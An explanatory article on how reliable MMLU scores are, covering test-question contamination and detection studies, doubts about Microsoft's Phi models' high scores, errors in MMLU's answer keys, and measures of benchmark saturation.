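Developers usually search training data for test questions by looking for long sequences of identical words or characters. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, note that OpenAI looked for 13 matching words for GPT-3 and 50 matching characters for GPT-4. They also cite Meta's finding that more than 10% of MMLU's test questions were highly contaminated in Llama 2's training data. When Meta adjusted for this, the largest model's score fell by only about a point.

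Other studies found small effects too. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found contamination rates from 1% to 47% across six multiple-choice tests. Contamination generally raised models' scores significantly on ARC and HellaSwag but made little difference on MMLU. Removing the MMLU questions found in DCLM did not lower the score of the model trained on it either. Leaked questions may appear only once or twice among trillions of tokens, which is probably too seldom for a model to memorise most of them.

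Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject, and flagged 13.8% as contaminated. They estimated that contamination adds four points to scores, but they got this figure by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and by 0.4, not by comparing scores on flagged and unflagged questions. Their rates for single subjects are also unreliable because each is based on only nine questions, so the 66.7% for philosophy is six questions out of nine.

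A filter that looks for matching text can mistake one question for another, because many abstract algebra questions give two statements and offer the same options, such as "True, True" and "False, False". It can also miss a question that someone has reworded.

### Training on reworded questions

Yang and colleagues tested how much a model could gain from reworded questions. They had a strong language model rewrite MMLU's test questions, and had it try again whenever a filter still recognised one. They fine-tuned two Llama 2 models on the results, going through them 16 times, and then gave the models the original test. These are the scores, in percent:

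| Training questions | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3 | 54.8 |
| Question reworded, options unchanged | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| Question and options reworded | 82.0 | 85.9 |
| Question translated into Chinese, options unchanged | 91.1 | 93.7 |
| Question and options translated into Chinese | 74.3 | 80.9 |

When both the questions and the options were reworded, the 13-billion-parameter model scored within a point of GPT-4's 86.4%. In three subjects the team checked, a filter for ten-word sequences caught none of the reworded or translated questions. The team got much better results by using software to shortlist training texts with a similar meaning, then asking GPT-4 whether each was a copy.

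This method found reworded versions of 76 test questions in part of Google's Flan data and 75 in WizardLM's, each about 0.5% of the test. Some may be coincidences. One of the Flan matches asks which meat is in a Reuben sandwich, a question two quiz writers could easily have written independently.

The experiment shows that a developer could cheat on MMLU without failing a standard check. It is poor evidence about accidental contamination, because 16 passes through a dataset of only test questions give a model far more exposure to them than ordinary web text would.

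### Guessing a hidden option

Outsiders can't search a company's secret training data, but they can test the model for signs that it has seen a question. For *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) removed MMLU questions whose options were closely related to one another, then hid one wrong option in each remaining question and asked the model to supply it. A question has many possible wrong answers, so an exact match suggests that the model has seen the original.

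According to the paper's abstract, ChatGPT supplied the exact missing option 52% of the time and GPT-4 57%. After the team trained ChatGPT on the test, its rate rose to nearly 100%.

Reddy M and Karmakar got much lower rates when they tried this on six newer models with their 513 questions. The average was 14.2%, and GPT-4o's rate was 15.6%. The two teams selected their questions differently, which may explain much of the gap. Reddy M and Karmakar still concluded that the models had memorised most of the questions, because a looser rule flagged 72.5% of them on average. Under that rule, a model only had to produce half the words of the hidden option or fill in one word missing from the question. A good language model can often fill in a missing word from context.

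A fair test needs questions that no model can have seen. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) compares how often Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed hidden options on existing tests and on newly generated questions. All three did so more often on the existing tests, including the machine-learning questions in MMLU-Pro. But they also guessed some of the new ones correctly, so an exact match doesn't prove that a model has seen a question.

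A model may also remember a wrong option without remembering the right answer. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) describes a more direct check, in which the text of the correct answer appears under all four letters. Only a model that remembers the letter from the original test can do better than guessing. The researchers studied why models can often pick the right option without seeing the question, and found that memorisation could not explain this ability.

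### Replacing the correct option

Another approach is to change a question so that a memorised answer no longer helps. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which made that the new correct answer. They tested 16 models on 13,346 altered MMLU questions, and also on 950 questions from a Spanish university entrance exam that had never been public. Some of the results on the English versions, in percent:

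| Model | MMLU | MMLU, altered | Private exam | Private exam, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 92 | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 87 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 85 | 69 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78 | 30 | 75 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 | 72 | 14 |

On average, models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. They could not have memorised the private exam, so most of the loss on MMLU must have a cause other than memorisation. The difference between the two losses may reflect contamination, but the exams also differ in subjects and difficulty. Sánchez Salido and colleagues' averages don't support their argument that models should lose less accuracy on translated questions, which the models are less likely to have seen. The loss on MMLU was slightly larger in Spanish than in English, and the loss on the private exam was about the same in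 both languages.

People also do worse when the right answer is "None of the above". *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which students' average fell by about a third, from 61.4% to 41.8%. The team tested 28 models on suitable MMLU questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score also fell by a third, from 90.1% to 60.3%, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. The team then trained a small Llama model on questions of this kind, and its score on them doubled from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its score on ordinary questions hardly changed. Much of the models' loss therefore probably came from a tendency to avoid "None of the above", which has little to do with leaked questions.

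Rewording a question is a gentler change. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite about 100 MMLU questions from six subjects, and the average score of their six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. When GPT-4o also replaced names with indirect descriptions, the average was 54.5%. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B lost about 14 points with either kind of rewriting, but GPT-4o gained nine points on the plain rewordings. The experiment has serious problems. On the original questions, GPT-4o scored only 58.8%, far below its usual result, and DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored 29.2%. The scoring program may have failed to extract many of their answers. The rewriting may also have made some questions harder or changed their correct answers.

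### MMLU-CF

If contamination inflates MMLU scores, models should do worse on new questions that are equally hard. Microsoft researchers made a new test, described in *MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024), after noticing that some models, given only an MMLU question, could reproduce its answer options word for word. They collected 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from the web and filtered them down to 20,000 in several rounds. They published half and kept the rest secret.

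The team reworded the questions, shuffled the options, and in about half the questions replaced one option with "None of the other choices". GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the secret half. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 86.3% to 68.8%, and Qwen2.5 72B from 85.3% to 71.6%.

Contamination explains only part of these drops, because Zhao and colleagues also made the test harder on purpose. They had GPT-4o rate questions from 0 to 9 for difficulty and chose mostly questions near 6, while nearly a third of MMLU's questions were below 4. They also reported GPT-4o's score after each change, which makes it possible to divide up its 14.6-point drop:

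| Step | GPT-4o's score (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.0 | – |
| New questions, unaltered | 79.8 | −8.2 |
| Text reworded | 78.6 | −1.2 |
| Options shuffled | 77.9 | −0.7 |
| Some options replaced | 73.4 | −4.5 |

The first step reflects both harder questions and any effect of contamination on MMLU, and the table doesn't separate the two. Replacing answer options makes questions harder for people too. Only the 1.9-point drop from rewording and shuffling looks much like an effect of memorisation.

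The new questions came from public websites, so models may have trained on the original versions. Rewording hides a question from a filter, but Yang and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model can still benefit from having seen another version. Zhao and colleagues also applied their three changes to MMLU, and GPT-4o's score fell more than it had on their own questions. That is better evidence of contamination, since both tests went through the same changes.

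### Hendrycks's argument from difficulty

In September 2024, Hendrycks gave The Cognitive Revolution two reasons to doubt that models had simply memorised MMLU. Models that had memorised the answers should score higher than the high 80s, the best scores at the time. Memorisation should also erase the differences between subjects, because a memorised answer is as easy to give in law as in marketing. Yet models still struggled with the subjects that had been hard two years earlier, such as professional law. He thought there were "a few bad apples" but that the leading labs didn't have this problem.

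His argument works well against the idea that models had memorised all the answers, since Yang and colleagues' Llama models scored 100% after training on the test itself. But their 13-billion-parameter model scored 85.9% after training on reworded versions of its questions, so a score in the high 80s doesn't rule out training data containing many close copies of the questions.

The argument is also weaker against partial contamination. Suppose that a model has memorised a share m of the questions in every subject and answers the rest with accuracy p. Its score is then:

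score = m + (1 − m) × p

A model that scores 88% after memorising a quarter of the questions answers 84% of the others correctly. The differences between subjects would also remain. If its real accuracy were 90% in marketing and 60% in law, it would score 92.5% and 70%. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 22.5, but law would still look much harder. Only near-total memorisation, or memorisation concentrated in the hard subjects, would remove the pattern that Hendrycks described.

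### How much leading models gained

The same formula gives a rough limit on how much contamination raised the scores of leading models. If a model scored 88% and had memorised the 13.8% of questions that Reddy M and Karmakar found online, its accuracy on the rest would be 86.1%, so contamination would have added about two points. If it had memorised the 27.7% that Xu and colleagues found in DCLM, the gain would be 4.6 points.

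These figures are calculated as if the model had memorised every leaked question, which is unlikely given how little difference contamination made to the scores of Llama 2 and DCLM. But the searches missed reworded copies, and nobody outside the companies can search their private data. Contamination most likely raised the scores of the leading 2024 models by one or two points, and a gain of more than five would require far more memorisation than anyone has found.

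A gain of that size is small compared with the rise in scores since GPT-3, but larger than many of the leads that companies advertised, such as Claude 3 Opus's 0.4-point lead over GPT-4. Weaker models can gain more, because they would otherwise get more of the leaked questions wrong. A model with a real accuracy of 50% would gain almost 14 points from memorising 27.7% of the test.

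## Small models with unusually high scores

In April 2022, Google's PaLM scored 69.3% on MMLU with 540 billion parameters. Two years later, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scored 68.8% with 3.8 billion, and it could run on a phone. Microsoft attributed the score to better training data. Critics suspected that the data helped the model with exams more than with other uses.

### The Phi recipe

Microsoft began the series with Phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), the team trained it on about 7 billion tokens of "textbook quality" text, some filtered from the web and some written by GPT-3.5. Microsoft withheld some details of how it generated the text, citing proprietary reasons.

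Phi-1.5 extended the method to common sense and general knowledge. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) describe how they chose 20,000 topics and had a language model write about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like material on them. They also trained a model of the same size on filtered web pages and code, with no model-written text. That model scored 30.9% on MMLU and Phi-1.5 scored 37.6%, so the synthetic textbooks probably helped.

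Later Phi models used much more of both ingredients. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) lists 40% synthetic text, 15% web pages rewritten by a model and 15% ordinary web pages. The rest was code, books and academic papers.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU (%) | A larger model in Microsoft's comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | Sep 2023 | 1.3 billion | 150 billion | 37.6 | Llama 2 7B, 45.3 |
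| Phi-2 | Dec 2023 | 2.7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 56.7 | Gemini Nano 2, 55.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | Apr 2024 | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 68.8 | GPT-3.5, 71.4 |
| Phi-3-medium | Apr 2024 | 14 billion | 4.8 trillion | 78.0 | Mixtral 8x7B, 70.5 |
| Phi-4 | Dec 2024 | 14 billion | 10 trillion | 84.8 | Llama 3.3 70B, 86.3 |

Microsoft's testing methods changed between releases, so small differences between rows mean little.

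The launch claims were sometimes stronger than the results. Microsoft Research's *Phi-2* announced a model that matched or beat others "up to 25x larger" on complex benchmarks. Microsoft said Phi-2 had beaten the larger model, Llama 2 70B, on coding and mathematics. In the post's table, Phi-2 led on coding, by 53.7 to 38.3, but trailed on mathematics, by 61.1 to 64.1, and on all three other groups of tests. Llama 2 70B was about 12 points ahead on MMLU.

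MMLU mattered more to the launch of Phi-3. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) cited Phi-3-mini's score in its abstract as evidence that the model rivalled GPT-3.5. Phi-3-mini also beat Llama 3 8B, which scored 66.5% in Microsoft's tests. Multiplying parameters by training tokens suggests that training Phi-3-mini took about a tenth as much computing power as training Llama 3 8B, excluding the power used to generate its synthetic data.

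The blog post *llama/phi-3, scaling laws, and the benchmarking conundrum* (2024) said Phi-3 could be seen as either a "benchmarkmaxxing" outlier or a genuine innovation. Interconnects' *Phi 3 and Arctic* described an initial impression that Phi-3 broke the usual relationship between training compute and MMLU scores, and a later suspicion that the relationship might be more robust.

### Suspicions and a satire

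Some suspected that test questions had leaked into the training data. In September 2023, the AI researcher Susan Zhang posted examples in which Phi-1.5 solved mathematics problems formatted like those in a benchmark, but failed when the format changed slightly. Either memorised questions or heavy training on a single format could explain this.

Days after Phi-1.5's release, Rylan Schaeffer, then a doctoral student at Stanford, published a satirical paper. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need* announced phi-CTNL (pronounced "fictional"), a model with one million parameters and perfect scores on a range of academic benchmarks. Its training data consisted entirely of those benchmarks. Schaeffer was parodying the Phi papers' titles and their claims that a small, high-quality dataset could produce better results than the usual scaling trends predicted. The parody showed why a high score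 means little when outsiders can't inspect the training data, but it offered no evidence that Microsoft had trained on test questions.

A developer can also raise scores without copying any questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) uses "shallow generalization" for gains that go beyond memorising a test but fall short of the broader ability the test is meant to measure. For example, a model might improve on some of a benchmark's questions after training on close copies of others. Synthetic exercises on thousands of academic topics could plausibly have a similar effect.

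Like many other developers, the Phi-4 team trained its model on the test task. It collected tens of millions of problems and solutions, and said that such data had contributed significantly to earlier models' academic performance. After pretraining, the team trained Phi-4 on about 250,000 pairs of better and worse continuations, more than half of them from multiple-choice questions. Phi-4's MMLU score rose from 82.8% to 84.8% during that stage.

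### Weak factual recall

Some people also suspected that Phi models had learned the contents of textbooks but little else. Microsoft partly intended this. The Phi-3 team removed facts from the training data, such as the result of a particular Premier League match, to leave more of a small model's capacity for reasoning.

Phi-3-mini did worse on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that a model answers without seeing any options. It scored 64.0%, while Mistral 7B scored 75.2% and GPT-3.5 scored 85.8%, even though Phi-3-mini was seven points ahead of Mistral 7B on MMLU. The 7-billion-parameter Phi-3-small scored 75.7% on MMLU but only 58.1% on TriviaQA. Microsoft acknowledged that Phi-3-mini could not store much factual knowledge and suggested connecting it to a search engine.

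An experiment by Abdin and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that MMLU can miss this weakness. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model entirely on synthetic data and compared it with Phi-3-medium, whose training data also included web pages. The synthetic-only model scored 0.8 points higher on MMLU but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA.

Microsoft chose against a data mixture with more synthetic text for Phi-4, even though in smaller trials it scored 3.3 points higher on MMLU than the mixture the team eventually used. It also scored 3 points lower on TriviaQA, and the team kept more web text to improve factual knowledge.

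Phi-4 still did badly on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. It scored 3.0, compared with 20.9 for Llama 3.3 70B and 39.4 for GPT-4o. Abdin and colleagues wrote that they had taught Phi-4 to decline questions it couldn't answer, which lowered its score but made it more useful. That is a fair defence of the 3.0, but it doesn't explain most of the gap, because they estimate that small models can answer only 5% to 10% of the questions correctly. They also acknowledged that Phi-4 sometimes invented biographies when asked about a plausible-sounding name.

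### Fresh arithmetic problems

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) looked for inflated scores using GSM1k, a new counterpart to the mathematics test GSM8K. The researchers' employer, Scale AI, paid people about $180,000 to write and check new problems without help from language models. The team kept the resulting 1,205 problems private.

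The team took care to match the difficulty of the two sets. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. When shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more often than the 20% expected from guessing. These are some of the models' scores, in percent:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
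| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Phi-1.5 | 32.4 | 27.4 | 5.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.1 | 55.7 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3-medium | 87.4 | 85.4 | 2.0 |

The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, and Yi models showed a smaller drop. The scores of the leading models of the time fell little or not at all. Most of Phi's ability was still real, since Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B. Llama 3 8B's score fell as much as Phi-2's, so synthetic textbooks can't be the only cause of such drops.

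Zhang and colleagues found that models which gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. This suggests that some models had partly memorised the test. The team found enough exceptions to doubt that leaks were the whole explanation. Developers might also have collected training data similar to GSM8K, or chosen the version of a model that scored best on it.

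GSM1k covers only arithmetic word problems, so its results apply to MMLU only by analogy. A model can get better at arithmetic by practising similar problems, but a practice question about contract law doesn't teach it virology. MMLU-CF, the closest equivalent for MMLU, was designed to be harder, so it can't isolate score inflation the way GSM1k can.

There is also a reason to doubt that stray web copies of test questions explain Phi's scores. *The Contamination Paradox* cites evidence that leaked questions have little or no effect on "overtrained" models, which are trained on far more text than is efficient for their size. Phi-4 was trained on about 700 tokens per parameter, so it is probably overtrained. But it went through its synthetic data almost 14 times and ordinary web pages only about once, so a test question that slipped into the synthetic data would have been much more likely to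 be memorised than one on a web page.

### Exam scores and user preference

People mostly use chatbots for open-ended requests, so another check is whether they like a model's answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena-Hard imitates this with a fixed set of difficult requests and uses GPT-4 as the judge. Microsoft reported both MMLU and Arena-Hard scores for its Phi-3.5 models:

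| Model | MMLU | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 78.9 | 37.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.7 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.3 | 42.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 69.0 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.1 | 25.7 |

Phi-3.5-MoE, which has 42 billion parameters but uses 6.6 billion for each token, beat GPT-4o mini on MMLU but got half its score on Arena-Hard. The smaller Phi-3.5-mini did better than Llama 3.1 8B on both tests, so the mismatch doesn't apply to every Phi model.

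There is less evidence from human votes. In *Lmsys Chat Arena*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a user who otherwise admired Phi-3-mini said it was doing badly on Chatbot Arena and blamed its tendency to add unrequested information.

Developers can also train for preference tests. Phi-4 scored 75.4 on Arena-Hard, almost as high as GPT-4o's score, but nine of those points came from a final round of training in which GPT-4o judged which answers were better. Similarly, in 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in Chatbot Arena that it had customised to appeal to voters. The site's operators said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

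### Microsoft's checks

When it launched Phi-2, Microsoft Research acknowledged that public benchmarks might leak into training data. It pointed to an earlier search for leaks in Phi-1's data and said that Phi-2 had also averaged higher than Mistral 7B on Microsoft's private tests.

The Phi-4 team compared its training data with 20 benchmarks, including MMLU, and removed texts that shared a 13-word sequence with a test question, unless the sequence was a common phrase. It also looked for texts that shared many 7-word sequences with a question. The team conceded that these methods can't catch every reworded question.

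The "Phi-4 Technical Report" also gives results from American high-school mathematics competitions held in November 2024, after the team had collected the model's training data. Phi-4 averaged more than 89 points out of 150, ahead of much larger models, although QwQ, a model that writes far longer chains of thought, scored 124.5. This is good evidence that Phi-4's mathematical ability was real, but little evidence of how well it knew the law, medicine and history in MMLU.

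Microsoft's private benchmark, PhiBench, covers a wider range of skills with questions the team wrote. Phi-4 scored 56.2 on it and GPT-4o scored 72.4, a gap of 16 points, compared with 3 on MMLU. The MMLU gap was smaller partly because GPT-4o had little room left to improve on that test. But Phi-4 also scored below GPT-4o mini (58.7) on PhiBench, despite beating it by three points on MMLU. Phi-4 trailed both models even though it had an advantage on PhiBench, which Microsoft used to guide its training.

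### Compact models since Phi-4

Distillation means training a small model on the output of a larger one, called the teacher. Abdin and colleagues wrote that earlier Phi models had largely distilled GPT-4, but that Phi-4 surpassed its teacher on some scientific and mathematical questions. Phi-4 scored 56.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while GPT-4o scored 50.6%.

Other developers adopted similar methods. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, partly on textbooks and exercises written by its earlier models. The 8-billion-parameter version scored well above the overall average of Llama 2 70B, a much larger model from two years earlier, even in its weakest group of MMLU subjects.

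Whether such gains carry over to new tests seems to depend on the kind of training. In Wang and Heckel's mathematics experiments, only the Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output kept its lead after equal practice, which suggests that distillation can teach more than a test's format.

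## Wrong answer keys and scores near the ceiling

When GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a few errors in the answer key hardly mattered. By mid-2024 the leading models got almost 90% of the questions right, so errors in the key could account for a large share of their apparent mistakes. Researchers began to count the errors in the key just as developers were starting to use harder tests.

### Checking 5,700 questions by hand

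In 2023 the YouTube channel AI Explained and the blogger Daniel Erenrich each published examples of errors in MMLU. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, made the first systematic count. Fourteen experts checked 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects. They looked for the original source of each question and compared the answer there with MMLU's. If they couldn't find the source, they consulted textbooks, government websites and similar references.

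They sorted the errors into five types. The percentages are estimates for the whole test:

- Unclear question (2.47%). One econometrics question refers to "equation 16" but doesn't include it.
- More than one correct answer (1.54%). A question in formal logic accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C but not F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, which means the same thing.
- Wrong answer in the key (1.42%). In some college chemistry questions, MMLU's answer differs from the one in the original source.
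- No correct answer (0.62%). This can happen when someone cuts five options to four and drops the right one.
- Unclear options (0.44%). For example, a program may have split one option into two.

The total is 6.49%, or about 911 of the test's 14,042 questions. The sampling margin is roughly ±0.9 points, mostly because the estimate for Professional Law, the largest subject, is based on 100 of its 1,534 questions.

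Virology was by far the worst subject, with errors in 57 of the 100 questions the experts checked, including 33 with a wrong answer in the key. In one question, the suggested way to prevent Ebola outbreaks is to send the American army to West Africa. But virology has only 166 questions, so its errors affect less than 1% of the test. Professional Law, with an error rate of 18%, accounts for about 30% of all the flawed questions. Most of its errors are questions with more than one correct answer, and many questions don't say which jurisdiction's law applies. The experts found no errors in nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched these labels to a larger pool of test data and found errors in 4.7% of STEM questions and 7.0% of the others.

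Some of these judgements are debatable. Gema and colleagues had three people check five of the worst subjects and measured how closely the checkers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.96 in formal logic but only 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality, so the 57% figure for virology is less certain than it looks.

MMLU also did badly in a broader review of benchmark quality. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) rated 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, with scores from 0 to 15 and a score of 10 counted as reasonably good. MMLU came last with 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. The criteria count equally and mostly concern design, documentation, working code and maintenance. The rating is therefore weak evidence of how many questions are wrong, but it is relevant to how easily users can report problems and get them fixed.

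### Effects on the rankings

Gema and colleagues released the 5,700 labelled questions as MMLU-Redux, so that testers can leave out the flawed ones. In five subjects with many errors, they compared ten leading models' scores on all the questions with their scores on only the sound ones. In virology, the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 57% to 93%, and its rank rose from 16th to joint first.

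That jump in rank is misleading because the first ranking included dozens of models from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, while the second included only the ten. Llama was eighth among those ten in the first ranking. The second ranking is also based on just 43 sound questions, so a single question separates the models in joint first place from those in joint fifth.

Another reported change can't be right. GPT-4's score supposedly fell from 91% on all the human sexuality questions to 43% on the sound ones. But the experts found that 83 of the 100 questions they checked were sound, and a model that missed about 9% of the whole subject can't have missed more than half of those 83. The two scores probably come from different test procedures, or one is a mistake. Gema and colleagues were right that errors in the test distort scores, but their evidence that these errors change the ranking of the leading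 models is weak.

Correcting errors in other benchmarks has had mixed effects on model rankings. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of a medical test in which removing 125 flagged questions raised the scores of all twelve models by two or three points. The order stayed the same, except that two tied models separated. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second highest after a revision. Errors in a test are most likely to change the order when the models make few real mistakes.

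### When every model disagrees with the key

Checking all of MMLU by hand would be very expensive, so Gema and colleagues tried to automate it. Their best system, Claude 3 Opus with passages from Wikipedia, caught 83% of the flawed questions but also flagged far too many questions without errors to be reliable.

Stronger models have made a simpler method possible. In a preprint of December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for questions on which every model chose the same answer and the key listed another. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran 5,406 MMLU questions through 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found 69 such questions.

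Yue and Vance resolved 63 of the 69 questions, and the key was wrong on all of them. The models' shared answer was right on 61. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose a different answer from both the models and the key. MMLU-Redux had already accounted for 34 of the errors, so 29 were new.

One question asks what happens to American net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. They were right, because GDP measures what a country produces. The purchase raises consumer spending and lowers net exports by the same amount, so GDP doesn't change.

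But unanimous disagreement misses most errors. The questions included 85 whose keys MMLU-Redux had already corrected, and the models unanimously disagreed with the old key on only 34, so the method would have missed the other 51 (60%). If it misses the same share of the remaining errors, the 63 confirmed errors imply a total of about 157 (63 ÷ 0.4), or 2.9% of the questions. This estimate is rough because the 85 corrected errors may be easier or harder to catch than the others.

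The method also depends on the test being easy for the models. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines medical questions for which eight candidate answers were identical. By the official keys, the shared answer was wrong on 13.4% of these questions from a standard medical exam and 79.0% of those from a much harder one. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) likewise treats agreement on an answer that differs from the key as a reason to check the question, not as proof of an error. Its researchers checked three flagged GPQA questions by hand and found independent evidence of a wrong key in only one.

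*From Small to Large* used a model to check the answer keys rather than relying on agreement alone. Claude Opus 5.5 answered each question before judging its key, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, re-examined every objection. Objections survived for 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models had missed, and for none of the 60 sampled questions that all twelve had answered correctly.

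### What a perfect model would score

If the only flaw in a test were a wrong key for 5% of the questions, a model that always knew the right answer would score 95%. It is tempting to conclude that MMLU's 6.49% error rate puts the ceiling at 93.5%. But only 1.42% of the questions have a wrong key, and a perfect model can still match the key on many of the others. The general formula is:

ceiling = 100 − Σ eᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

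Here eᵢ is the percentage of questions with a given type of error, and pᵢ is the chance that a perfect model matches the key on them. The percentages in the table below come from Gema and colleagues' figures. The chances are assumptions. They assume that the model guesses blindly when no option is right, chooses between two options when several are right, and has even odds of matching the key when the wording is unclear.

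| Type of question | Share of the test (%) | Chance of matching the key | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 93.51 | 100% | 93.51 |
| Unclear question | 2.47 | 50% | 1.24 |
| Unclear options | 0.44 | 50% | 0.22 |
| More than one correct answer | 1.54 | 50% | 0.77 |
| No correct answer | 0.62 | 25% | 0.16 |
| Wrong key | 1.42 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Total | 100 | | 95.9 |

If a model could always work out what an unclear question meant, the ceiling would be 97.3%. Results suggest that models usually can. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93% on all the questions about logical fallacies and 96% on the sound ones, so it must have matched the answer key on roughly 84% of the flawed ones, most of which were merely unclear. In virology, where wrong keys were more common, the same calculation gives about 37%.

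A real model could score above this ceiling by making the same mistakes as the key, or by memorising them. Gema and colleagues noticed that models did as well on flawed questions as on sound ones in Professional Law and Formal Logic, and suggested memorisation as a possible reason. Another explanation is that most of the flawed questions in both subjects have more than one right answer, so a model can match the key without having memorised it.

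### The top scores since GPT-4

The top score rose only from 86.4% with GPT-4 to 88.7% with GPT-4o, excluding Gemini Ultra's 90.0%, which depended on voting. In September 2024, Hendrycks forecast that ten times GPT-4's computing power would take a model past 90% and end MMLU's usefulness for comparing the best models.

Soon afterwards, OpenAI and DeepSeek passed 90% with reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 91.8% for the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1 and 90.8% for DeepSeek-R1.

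DeepSeek-R1 scored about two points higher than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. The gain came from further training in reasoning, not from pretraining a much larger model. Hendrycks was right about the score and MMLU's declining usefulness, but he had expected scale to be the cause. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, also passed 90%.

With a ceiling of 96% or 97%, a perfect model could beat o1's score by only about five points. If o1 handled the flawed questions as well as a perfect model would, they would account for between a third and a half of its answers that were marked wrong. For GPT-3, which missed 56% of the questions, the share was less than a tenth.

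### Measuring saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a numerical measure of saturation and calculates it for 60 benchmarks, six of which are MMLU or tests derived from it. The paper distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the leading models score just as close together but still far from the ceiling. A stagnant benchmark can separate models again when a better kind of model appears.

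Their index compares the gap between the best model and the fifth best with the uncertainty in that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. An index near 1 means the gap is tiny compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as highly saturated at 0.7 or above, and 29 of the 60 reached that level.

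The result depends heavily on how they calculate the noise. They use the square root of the number of questions to stop a few enormous tests from dominating the results, so MMLU's 14,042 questions count as about 118. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 91%. The standard error is then 3.6 points and the index is 0.93, which is very high saturation. With the full number of questions, the standard error is 0.33 points and the index is almost zero.

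When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index with the full number of questions, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation category out of five. So the index is more useful for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated. For MMLU, sampling error matters less than differences in prompts and scoring methods, or errors in the answer key.

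A benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. MMLU's size helped it keep distinguishing between models, although its age made saturation more likely.

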